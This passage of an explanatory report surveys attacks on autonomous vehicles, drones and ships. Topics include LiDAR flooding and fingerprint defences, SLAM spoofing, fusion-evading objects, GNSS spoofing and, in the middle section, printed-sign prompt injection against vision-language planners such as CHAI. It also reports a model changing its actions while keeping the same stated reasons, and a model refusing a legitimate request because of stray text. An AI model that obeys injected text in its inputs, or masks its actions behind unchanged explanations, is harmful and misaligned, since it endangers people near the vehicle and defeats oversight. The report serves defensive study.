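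P(match) = T / A, up to a maximum of 1.

If the gap between attack pulses is 50 times the tolerance, 2% of measurements match, rising to all of them once the gap is no longer than the tolerance. Accidental interference stays near the low end of this range because another LiDAR sends comparatively few pulses in any one direction, whereas an attacker chooses the pulse rate.

The flooding attack from the 2023 study succeeded only 2.1% of the time against fingerprinting. For the 2025 study, the team concentrated the pulses on the part of the scan that contained the object. In indoor tests, this removed at least 96% of the points in the target area on two LiDAR models with fingerprinting.

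On the road, the new attack was less effective. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian from a fingerprinted LiDAR every time beyond 40 metres, 87% of the time between 30 and 40 metres, and 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. In that closest range, the detection software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time even without an attack, so the 50% figure overstates the attack's effect. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses, and expect better equipment to fix this.

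Manufacturers could make a fingerprint harder to match by using a longer sequence of pulses, but eye safety limits how much laser light a LiDAR may emit. Doubling the number of pulses at the same strength doubles the average power, so keeping the power the same requires weaker pulses, which shortens the range. The echo from a surface wider than the beam weakens with the square of the distance, so dividing the energy of one pulse among four would roughly halve the range if the receiver had to detect each pulse separately.

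In *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) vary the relative strength of two pulses as well as the interval between them. Both pulses lose the same fraction of their light on the way to the target and back, so the ratio of their strengths stays the same. An attacker has to match both the interval and the ratio. Under a flooding attack, a prototype got none of its measurements right without the added check and 73% right with it.

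That result is preliminary because the team worked indoors, applied the check to recorded data, and tested it only against the original flooding attack, not the concentrated version. An attacker who relayed the LiDAR's own pulses back to it could reproduce both the interval and the ratio, so stopping that would take a further defence.

### False positions

Many self-driving vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. Software compares each new point cloud with a stored map or earlier scans and calculates the movement that best aligns them. The software tolerates gaps, because passing trucks often hide walls and kerbs, so an attack at a random spot usually has little effect. The software is most vulnerable in open places, where the few useful landmarks may all lie in one direction.

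*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) used this weakness to choose where to attack. In simulation, choosing the location this way raised the average position error of a flooding attack from 1.1 to 14.1 metres. The team then attacked a real ground vehicle running three positioning programs in turn. Flooding shifted the calculated position by 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and adding false points shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres. On a local road, an error of 0.29 metres is enough to put a car's wheels on the lane line. However, the vehicle had no other sensor to check its position, and the team had limited its LiDAR's range to 50 metres.

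*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a later attack that also works in places with plenty of landmarks. The attacker must know the LiDAR's scan pattern, so randomising the LiDAR's timing may hinder the attack. The paper also presents a defence that uses inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. The defence suppressed the sudden position errors, but it is hard to tune for an unfamiliar route.

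Inertial sensors are a good check on LiDAR because they use no outside signal that a laser could alter. Their errors build up over time, though, so they cannot replace LiDAR for long. Satellite navigation can correct this drift, but attackers can falsify its signals too.

### Adding a camera

A laser aimed at the LiDAR may erase a pedestrian from the point cloud, but the pedestrian still appears in the camera image. Most self-driving systems therefore combine LiDAR and camera data, a method called sensor fusion.

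How well this protects a car depends on how its software handles conflicting sensor reports. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to cause needless braking. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, fooling one is enough to hide a pedestrian, but causing needless braking requires fooling both. According to *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks to their effects on the vehicle, hiding an object from the LiDAR can lead to a collision only if the LiDAR dominates the fusion.

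A second LiDAR may help less than a camera against laser attacks. Sato and colleagues point out that LiDARs scanning the same area interfere with each other, so a car with several LiDARs probably has only one covering each area.

Fusion also relies on an attacker being unable to deceive both sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a single object could deceive both, because its shape affects both the laser points and the camera image. They searched for small changes to the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, that would make the fusion software miss the objects. This was a white-box attack, meaning they had full knowledge of the software.

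A 3D-printed object evaded detection by a LiDAR on a real vehicle in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature test with a camera and a LiDAR, the attack succeeded 85% to 90% of the time across 20 positions. Collisions occurred only in a simulator, where a car running Baidu's Apollo driving system hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. In effect, the object is a deliberately designed common cause of failure for both sensors.

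More recent work needs less knowledge of the target. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to repeatedly revise the description of a pedestrian-like figure. Other software turned the description into a 3D object and inserted it into recorded driving scenes. The attacker could see only the final output of two detectors, one using the camera and the other using both camera and LiDAR. With up to 800 queries per scene, the search produced figures that both detectors missed in 64% of trials, compared with 1% for ordinary generated figures.

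The study also gives some support to fusion. Figures found using feedback from the camera detector alone evaded that detector 78% of the time but the fusion detector only 23%, about the same as the 20% for ordinary figures. Errors found against one detector did not carry over to the other, so the attacker had to search against both.

The 64% also needs some caution because the test counted only detections labelled as a pedestrian. A pedestrian that the software recognized as some other obstacle would count as missed, even though a car might still brake.

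Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated the reverse attack, in which a false object appears in both sensors at the same place. They inserted cars and pedestrians from other recorded scenes into the camera and LiDAR data, and the detection software accepted 85.5% of the 400 objects. Because they edited the data directly, the result does not show that an attacker at the roadside could produce two convincing signals and align them within tens of milliseconds. None of these fusion studies deceived both sensors on a full-size vehicle that was driving itself.

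### Rain, dust and stray light

Raindrops and dust also return echoes where there is no obstacle. These echoes mostly appear as isolated points, while points on cars and walls cluster together, so a common filter deletes any point without close neighbours. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried two filters of this general kind on data from a flooding attack in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*. The filters removed some of the false points but could not bring back any objects, because the attack had left almost no real points in the area.

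LiDARs normally keep only the strongest peak of the received signal. An earlier neural network, Neural DSP, used the full signal and improved detection, especially in fog. When Yoshida and colleagues adapted it to simulated flooding attacks, it recovered at most 49% of the points. PULSAR-Net, which they designed for such attacks, recovered about 86% under the same conditions.

PULSAR-Net detects attacks using the fact that many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once in different directions. Real echoes return at different times because they come from different surfaces. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR, so the same false pulses reach all its receivers together. The network learns to mark this shared pattern as an attack, and the LiDAR then uses the strongest remaining peak.

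The team also tested PULSAR-Net on a production-ready LiDAR under a real flooding attack. With the network, detection software found 92% of the vehicles hidden by the attack in stationary scenes and 73% in driving scenes, at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h, compared with almost none without it. PULSAR-Net processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a self-driving car. However, the test used an existing attack, not one designed to defeat the network.

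Flooding is easier to detect than to undo. Sato and colleagues expect the random scatter of points to be easy to recognize. In *From Lab to Road*, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025) developed a detector that checks the LiDAR's raw timing data for an attack's characteristic frequencies. But as Nonaka and colleagues note, such a detector cannot restore an echo that the attack has replaced, so the car needs another way to find obstacles.

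A camera may be a better backup during a laser attack than in thick fog, which degrades both the camera and the LiDAR. But a laser attack may come without the warning that fog gives drivers and operators. Slowing down is a sensible response to both. However, as with a fake speed limit, an attacker may want the car to slow down, and setting off its attack detector would be enough to make it do so.

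## Written signs that vision-language models treat as commands

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text or, in some robots and cars, actions. Developers hope such models will help vehicles handle rare situations, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. But the models also read text in images, so someone can sometimes hold up a printed sign and get a model to follow its words instead of the operator's instructions. Researchers call this prompt injection because the sign adds to the prompt, the text that gives the model its task.

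### Why a model follows a sign

One part of the model converts the camera image into lists of numbers, and another does the same with the operator's typed instruction. A language model then processes both together. It cannot reliably distinguish the operator's commands from those on a poster across the street.

A vehicle can't ignore all the writing it sees. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that a "road closed" sign should override an order to drive ahead, while an advertisement should not.

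Unlike an adversarial patch, a written command is legible to anyone, and the model reads it correctly. The model then makes the mistake of treating the words as an instruction it should follow.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured these two steps separately. They photographed a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, with a printed note in view, and asked three models to plan the arm's next move. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore almost exactly

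P(success) = P(mention) × P(comply, given a mention).

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies after mentioning it | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Gemini mentioned the notes more often than GPT-4o but was less likely to follow them, so the two were about equally vulnerable. Better visual perception alone would not make either model less vulnerable, and might make it more so.

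### How CHAI designs a sign

The best-known attack of this kind on vehicles is CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI"). Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed it at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University and presented it at the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). It is a black-box attack, although the attacker knows the model's task and standing instructions.

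Holding up a sign with an obvious command often fails. In one driving scene, a one-word sign had no effect until the researchers changed its colours. CHAI therefore searches for a wording and colours that work from many viewpoints:

maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Here π is the design of the sign, Iᵢ is one of several images of the scene, and g adds the sign to the image. The model f receives the resulting image with the operator's prompt p, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of images on which the sign works.

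The search has two stages. First, a language model generates short phrases, gets feedback on which ones worked and generates more, until it has a list of about ten. Then an optimiser tries random combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the best and focuses its next attempts on similar combinations.

### Results in four settings

The researchers attacked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model that can run on a vehicle's own hardware. They used four settings:

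- A drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two simulated rooftops, and the sign is on the crowded one.
- A driving program called DriveLM chooses an action from real street photographs, to which the researchers added the sign digitally.
- A drone program called CloudTrack looks for a police car in simulated streets, and the sign is on a civilian car.
- A small robotic car in a university building faces another robot blocking its way, with a printed sign on the obstacle or beside it.

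The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose what the attacker wanted. The first three settings used images that were not part of the search.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
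| Robotic car, sign on obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the driving test, InternVL made the mistake the attacker wanted a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often than InternVL did, which the researchers attribute to its better reading.

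GPT-4o's explanations show that it had noticed the danger. In one test with the robotic car, it wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that doing so was safe.

The team also had a simulated drone fly a complete approach. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs with a sign.

SceneTAP, an earlier attack that also puts text into a scene, designs each sign for a single known image and cannot improve a sign that fails. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 6% of landing cases and 77% of tracking cases, compared with 73% and 92% for CHAI on the same images. Adversarial patches also did worse than CHAI in the landing task, although the researchers tested them on a different model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image worked 10% of the time, and one covering 64% worked 40% of the time.

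A sign's wording matters more than its colours, but the colours can determine whether the attack succeeds. With plain colours, CHAI's phrases succeeded in 25.5% of landing cases against GPT-4o, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.8%. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the team does not yet know why. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples, so bystanders may not understand a sign that the model follows.

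Burbano and colleagues proposed defences but tested none. They attacked general-purpose models not trained specifically for driving, and one of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. More recent models are still vulnerable. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), instructions hidden in images succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. That study concerned documents more than street scenes, so its rates do not apply directly to vehicles.

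### Tests on newer driving models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which produces the vehicle's path as well as text. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Alpamayo, in which one component writes a short chain of reasoning about the scene and another plots a path from the images and that reasoning. False text may therefore affect the path.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that small changes to Alpamayo 1.5's typed navigation commands could alter its reasoning and its path. In two of the tests, these changes altered the reasoning in about 40% of cases after roughly ten queries. But an attacker at the roadside cannot type into the car, and the study did not show that a sign would have the same effect.

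*Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes an attack that alters camera images so that Alpamayo's actions change while its stated reasons stay the same. It is a white-box attack on digital images, so it is hard to carry out on a road. But it weakens one proposed safeguard, having a person or program check the model's stated reasons for signs of manipulation.

Text in a scene can also delay a robot's response. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for longer, which could be dangerous if the robot has to react quickly.

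### Which vehicles let such a model act

None of these studies tested written commands on a production vehicle, so how far their results apply to such vehicles depends on what the model does in each study.

The Chinese carmaker XPeng gives its model the most direct role in driving. It began the full rollout of its second-generation vision-language-action system on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). The system links perception, decisions and vehicle control, according to *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). This is the closest match to the driving program that CHAI attacked. But XPeng trained its model for driving, and a human driver supervises it, so the risk can only be estimated by testing the car, not from CHAI's 82%.

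Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but their vision-language model has a smaller role. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes its output as "hints" and calls such models too slow for real-time control. The hints can still affect the route. In an example from Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model detects a burning vehicle beside a clear lane and prompts the car to turn around or go another way. A deceptive sign might cause a detour more easily than a collision, because faster software handles immediate control and a separate system checks every path.

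It is less clear whether the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an Alpamayo model itself. Electrek reported that NVIDIA's chief executive had confirmed the car would ship with Alpamayo's reasoning capabilities. However, NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as "teachers" that run in data centres, where developers use them to train smaller models for cars. These statements could both be true if the CLA runs one of the smaller models.

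Developers also use Alpamayo offline to label recordings and evaluate other models. A sign in a recording cannot immediately affect how a car drives, but it could cause a wrong label that ends up in the training data of a model that does drive.

The evidence on drones comes from research systems. Burbano and colleagues note that several commercial flight controllers let users connect off-the-shelf models, so an operator could build a drone with the weakness they found. This does not show how many such drones, if any, are in service.

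### Old signs and stray text

A road crew may forget to remove a detour sign after the work ends. A model that follows it makes the same mistake as one that follows a fake sign, and a human driver might well follow it too. Writing that was never meant for traffic can also mislead a model. Chang and colleagues added a billboard with a right-turn arrow to a street photograph, and a model told to drive ahead turned right. In a test with a real robot arm, a phrase in a nearby artwork made the model refuse a legitimate request. These are single examples, so they don't establish how often such errors happen.

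In an experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as a name for a basket, did not mislead any of the models in 1,350 trials. Notes that imitated an order from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials against GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had phrased the task. Most stray text resembles the labels, but an attacker would choose to imitate an order.

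Attackers can fool models with less carefully designed signs in some tasks. In CHAI's tracking test, phrases in plain colours were enough to fool GPT-4o 87% of the time. A retired patrol car that still has its old lettering might cause the same error by accident.

An attacker can show a command on a screen and switch it off before anyone inspects the scene, as with the infrared display. But if the vehicle kept its recordings, the command would still be readable in them, unlike an adversarial patch.

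### Separating instructions from observations

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore any instructions in the scene. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% for Gemini but only from 27.0% to 6.7% for GPT-4o. Covering all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack. This may be practical for a sorting robot, but not for a car, which has to read road signs.

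Chang and colleagues tested an image-editing model with a filter that removed all written instructions. The filter blocked every misleading instruction, but it also made the model miss every legitimate notice, such as a copyright warning. Their alternative divides the work among three calls to the model. The first lists the writing in the image, the second classifies it as a legitimate constraint or an attempt to change the task, and the third plans the action. With this method, misleading text succeeded at most 5.3% of the time in the same tests, and the model followed at least 80% of the legitimate notices.

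The judging step is essential. When the researchers used only the first step, misleading text became more effective against six of the seven models they tested. The largest increases were from 5.5% to 36.0% for Gemini and from 11.5% to 29.1% for Claude. A likely reason is that models follow typed text more readily than text in images, so copying a sign into typed text may give it more authority. *Render Before Reading* (2026) bases a defence for other kinds of AI system on the same difference. Three calls also take longer than one, which is a problem in a moving car.

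Authentication would let a vehicle follow only instructions from approved sources. Burbano and colleagues consider this workable in a closed setting such as a household, but not on a public street, where a car may need to obey a road worker it has never encountered. Authentication also would not help with the forgotten detour sign, which is genuine.

### Checking the action

Another remedy is to compare the proposed action with the rest of the scene. If a sign marks a roof as safe but the camera shows people on it, the drone should reject the sign. This check works for outdated signs as well as fake ones because it does not depend on who put the sign there.

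The check is weaker if the same model performs it. Samarakoon and colleagues asked each model, in a separate call, whether its plan matched the operator's command. Attacks still succeeded 4.1% of the time against GPT-4o and 2.9% against Gemini, mostly with notes that imitated an authority. The note was still in the picture during the second call, so the same note could mislead both the planner and the checker.

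A model may also fail to recognise a physical hazard. *EnvTrap* (2026) tested seven robot models in scenes that researchers had changed to make the usual action dangerous. On average, the models triggered the hazard 83.6% of the time. The study didn't test whether the models could spot the danger when asked, but its results are a reason not to rely on a model to check itself.

A separate safety layer can block an action without reading the sign. The software NVIDIA announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety system alongside the driving AI. Waymo's layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, though it also uses AI. If a sign caused the driving model to enter an occupied crossing, LiDAR and radar would still detect the pedestrians, and the layer could stop the car.

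Such a layer would probably allow an unnecessary stop or a legal turn onto the wrong street, since neither breaks a physical limit or a traffic law. It also would not stop a police drone from following the wrong car at a safe distance.

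## False satellite-navigation signals aboard ships and aircraft

Stickers, lasers and written signs interfere with how a vehicle perceives its surroundings, but a ship in open water or an aircraft above cloud has few landmarks to perceive and gets its position mainly from satellites. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, also supply the time. Anyone who can imitate their signals can change the position a vehicle calculates without touching the vehicle or the satellites.

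So far, such interference has mostly affected conventional automation, not AI. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), a guide from the airlines' trade association, lists flight computers, terrain warnings, the position broadcasts that aircraft send to each other, and text messages between pilots and controllers. But drones and autonomous vessels use the same signals, often with nobody on board to notice a wrong position.

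### Position from travel times

Each satellite broadcasts the time and its orbit. A receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. An error of one microsecond in the travel time changes that distance by about 300 metres.

The satellites carry atomic clocks, but an ordinary receiver has a cheap one, and its error changes every distance by the same unknown amount. For satellite i, the measured distance is

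ρᵢ = |sᵢ − p| + c × b + noise,

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, p the receiver's position, b the receiver's clock error and c the speed of light. The receiver has to find three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals are extremely weak on arrival. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 100 km away would be 40,000 times as strong. This makes jamming fairly easy. A jammed receiver loses the satellites and stops giving a position, which the crew usually notices.

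Spoofing takes more skill than jamming, and the receiver keeps giving a position, which may be wrong. In *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI*, Alnadaf (2026) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, warns that the receiver may not detect spoofing. In 2003, an ICAO conference proposed no specific measures against spoofing because experts thought it was difficult to do and easy to detect with normal procedures. According to ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters and Proposal for Discussion* (2026), spoofing was indeed difficult at the time.

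### Why a fault check can miss a false position

A receiver usually picks up more than four satellites, and aircraft receivers use the extra measurements to look for faults. Starting from a rough position, the receiver subtracts the distances it would expect there from the distances it measured. For small corrections, the differences follow a linear equation:

y = Gx + noise.

Here y lists the differences, one for each satellite, and x lists the corrections to the position and the clock. The matrix G describes the geometry, meaning how much each distance changes for every metre of movement or clock error. The receiver chooses the corrections x̂ that fit the measurements best in the least-squares sense:

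x̂ = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀy.

The part of the measurements that this fit cannot explain is the residual:

r = y − Gx̂.

If one satellite has a bad clock, its measured distance disagrees with the others, r grows well beyond the normal noise, and the check raises an alarm.

An attacker can instead send a complete set of signals that agree with one another but correspond to a position displaced by d. The receiver then measures y + Gd, and the calculation gives

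new position = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀ(y + Gd) = x̂ + d,

new residual = (y + Gd) − G(x̂ + d) = r.

The position has moved by exactly d, but the residual has not changed. A stricter alarm threshold would not help, because the false signals are as consistent with each other as the genuine ones.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a ship can only move along an east–west line and receives signals from three satellites, one on the eastern horizon, one overhead and one on the western horizon. Moving a metre east shortens the first distance by a metre, leaves the second unchanged and lengthens the third by a metre. A clock error lengthens all three measured distances equally. The best estimate of the movement east is the western difference minus the eastern difference, divided by two, and the best estimate of the clock error is the average of all three differences.

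| | Change in measured distances (east, overhead, west) | Error in position | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty satellite | +60, 0, 0 m | 30 m west | 10, −20, 10 m |
| Consistent false set | −300, 0, +300 m | 300 m east | 0, 0, 0 m |

The fault is easy to detect against noise of a few metres. The false set of distances shifts the ship's calculated position ten times as far but leaves no residual. An attacker can also falsify only the time by adding 300 metres to all three distances, which shifts the clock by one microsecond and also leaves no residual.

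Independent faults are unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, just as random noise is unlikely to produce an adversarial example. A second receiver adds little protection if the same false signals reach both.

Spoofing is harder in practice than in theory. The genuine signals still reach the receiver, and mixing them with false ones can leave a large residual. To take over smoothly, the attacker must also know the target's position fairly accurately. Otherwise the reported position jumps, and even simple software can detect a ship that appears to move a kilometre in a second.

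### Counting interference

The most widely quoted count is 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. The data come from incident reports collected by IATA, although EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) credits the count to ICAO. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) presented the data to an ICAO regional meeting in Doha. The count consists of 25,756 reports of jamming, up 58% over the period, and 10,497 of spoofing, up 375%, for a combined rate of 0.77 events per 1,000 flights.

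The true number is certainly higher. For the same period, Faqir puts the number of GPS signal losses in aircraft's own recordings at 998,073, although interference may not have caused all of them. A working group organized by OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated that 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in a single month in the summer of 2024, about four times the number of spoofing reports in IATA's 21 months of data. *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), from RNTF, a US group that campaigns for backups to GPS, cites an estimate that spoofing is 50 times more frequent than reported.

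Reporting is especially patchy in Asia. In May 2025, ICAO's regional office told a meeting that it had received no incident reports since the previous year. After it asked again, Thailand sent compiled data and India sent hundreds of individual forms, more than the office could process.

The rate of recorded signal losses doubled between 2021 and 2024, then levelled off. IATA found 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Faqir's presentation gave a higher rate for 2023 and 2024, so the trend is more reliable than the exact rate. Reported spoofing has grown faster, with nearly three times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*.

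These figures do not separate attacks from accidents. ICAO's definition of jamming covers only intentional interference, while Faqir's also includes unintentional interference. IATA's list of possible sources includes broken television transmitters and the small jammers that some people carry for privacy.

Even deliberate interference is seldom aimed at airliners. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), published by CANSO, an association of air traffic control organizations, states that civil operators are not the direct targets but are affected when they fly near conflict zones. Airlines can plan for military jamming somewhat as they plan for bad weather, because it has known hotspots. Planners can warn crews and choose routes with other navigation aids. However, the people responsible for the jamming can deliberately move it or change their method.

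False positions can trigger an aircraft's warnings to pull up when there is no terrain nearby. Faqir reports 15,023 recorded terrain warnings during cruise, when a collision with the ground is least likely. Crews who often hear false warnings may be slower to react to a real one. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA also found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover, long enough for an aircraft to leave the affected area and still lack GPS when it lands. According to RNTF, about a quarter of the roughly 6,000 spoofing incidents that the European aviation regulator counted in 2025 happened during approach.

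In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot detect some of these threats as they occur. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) summarizes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Tools for continuous monitoring exist, but FAA officials said the agency lacked them, mainly because of budget constraints. The FAA therefore investigates incidents only after somebody reports them. GAO made nine recommendations and thinks the FAA should start with a complete assessment of the threats.

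The causes in GAO's examples vary. In 2012, a truck driver passing Newark Airport accidentally interfered with a GPS system there. In 2022, interference around Dallas delayed more than 230 departures, and Denver's airport had a separate incident. GAO describes the Dallas incident as a spoofing attack and the Denver incident as a jamming attack, but names no attacker for either.

### Northern Europe in November 2026

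On 9 November 2026, aircraft over the southern North Sea lost GPS for 19 minutes. The data analysis company HEXBIRD estimates in *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026) that about 80 aircraft lost it, while *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön* (Wallenrud, 2026) gives 140. Seven aircraft had navigation problems while landing at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and controllers guided them down safely. *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that one KLM crew said both its GPS systems had failed. Dutch air traffic control considers jamming plausible and says safety did not suffer, according to Dagblad010's *Gps-signaal van tientallen vliegtuigen bij Schiphol verstoord* (2026).

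HEXBIRD placed the source at sea level, north of the Dutch island of Texel, by analysing which aircraft had a line of sight to it. The Earth's curvature makes this possible. A straight line from the sea surface can reach an aircraft at height h from a distance of about

√(2 × R × h),

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. That gives about 357 km for an aircraft at 10 km and 113 km for one at 1 km. A transmitter on the sea therefore affects high aircraft much farther away than low ones. The affected area, which Wallenrud puts at 510 km across, is small enough for a single source to have covered it at cruising height.

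The location alone does not establish who was responsible. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, three of them sailing as an arms convoy with a naval escort. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) concludes that the evidence suggests Russian naval vessels were responsible. But according to Wallenrud, HEXBIRD's founder, John Wiseman, says the data can neither confirm nor rule out any particular actor. Gore-Langton reports that there is no proof against the ships and that the Dutch regulator is investigating.

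A longer disturbance followed in the Baltic region from 21 to 23 November. The tracking service Flightradar24 found that 40% to 50% of aircraft flying to and from Stockholm's Arlanda airport had experienced GPS interference. In *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden*, Andersen (2026) reports differing accounts from two Swedish agencies. The air navigation service said that the trouble was over Finnish airspace near the Åland islands, that Arlanda had no problems and that air traffic control remained safe. The transport agency called the incident serious and said it was probably the first time it had seen so much interference over several days. The two accounts may be compatible, since an aircraft can lose GPS on the way without disrupting the airport.

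The transport agency saw no sign of a solar storm or another natural cause, but would not blame a foreign state without concrete evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). The interference coincided with a drone attack on a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland, though ForUA's *Росія могла влаштувати GPS-блокаду в Балтійському регіоні, щоб залякати сусідів* (2026) reports that Swedish authorities had not confirmed any connection. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) reports that a Danish naval officer suspected Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship that had switched off its tracker. It also describes a Finnair flight that broke off its approach to Kuopio because of interference, then landed on time from another direction.

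### A tanker collision

Accidents at sea are even harder to attribute. In June 2025, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz during widespread GPS interference in the region. Two days earlier, Front Eagle's broadcast position had placed it on land in Iran. Interference was an obvious possible cause, but the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates said preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. The earlier false position does not establish what the crews saw on their screens when the ships collided, and officers can also use radar and their own eyes to avoid another ship.

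### Vessels and drones without a crew

In 2013, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys tested spoofing on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission. The team's false GPS signals gradually shifted the yacht's calculated position to one side, and the crew steered the other way to correct an error that did not exist. After several corrections, the yacht was on a parallel track hundreds of metres from its planned route. Its navigation equipment gave no alarm, and the electronic chart showed it on course.

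The researchers explained that a slow attack of this kind can look like the effect of an ocean current. Ships routinely drift sideways, and a good officer or autopilot corrects for it.

The yacht's crew did not detect the false signals, though near a coast someone might have noticed a lighthouse in the wrong place. An autonomous vessel has no crew to make this check, so its designers need to provide a substitute, such as software that compares radar echoes of the coastline with a chart. There is less time to detect an error on a drone. In a test by the same university in 2012, false signals indicated that a hovering helicopter drone was climbing, so its autopilot made it descend sharply and a safety pilot had to take over.

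Machine learning may make navigation more vulnerable to false satellite signals. Satellite positions are nearly always right in records of ordinary trips, so a model trained on those records will probably rely heavily on satellite positions. If an operator later retrains the model on trips that included spoofing, the false positions also poison the training data. Conventional systems can have both problems if engineers tune them on the same records, but it is harder to find out how much a learned model relies on each sensor.

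### Solar storms and a loose cable

A solar storm can drown out satellite signals or bend and delay them in the upper atmosphere. The resulting errors are partly correlated, because signals that cross the same region share part of their delay. That shared part can shift the calculated position and clock without raising the residual, as a spoofer's false signals do. However, these errors are typically metres or tens of metres, and nobody chooses their direction. Storms also affect large regions at once, and observatories can confirm them independently, which is how Sweden's transport agency could check for one.

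Receiver faults can be closer to spoofing in their effects. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995. US investigators found that the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It showed the change only in small letters on its display. For about 34 hours the autopilot steered by an increasingly inaccurate position, until the ship was 17 miles off course.

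The bridge also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a ground-based radio navigation network, but the officers did not compare its position with the GPS position. The investigators criticized both the design of the equipment and the officers' overreliance on the automation. Comparing the two positions would probably also have exposed a spoofer who was falsifying only GPS, so it is one of the safety measures that work against both spoofing and physical failures.

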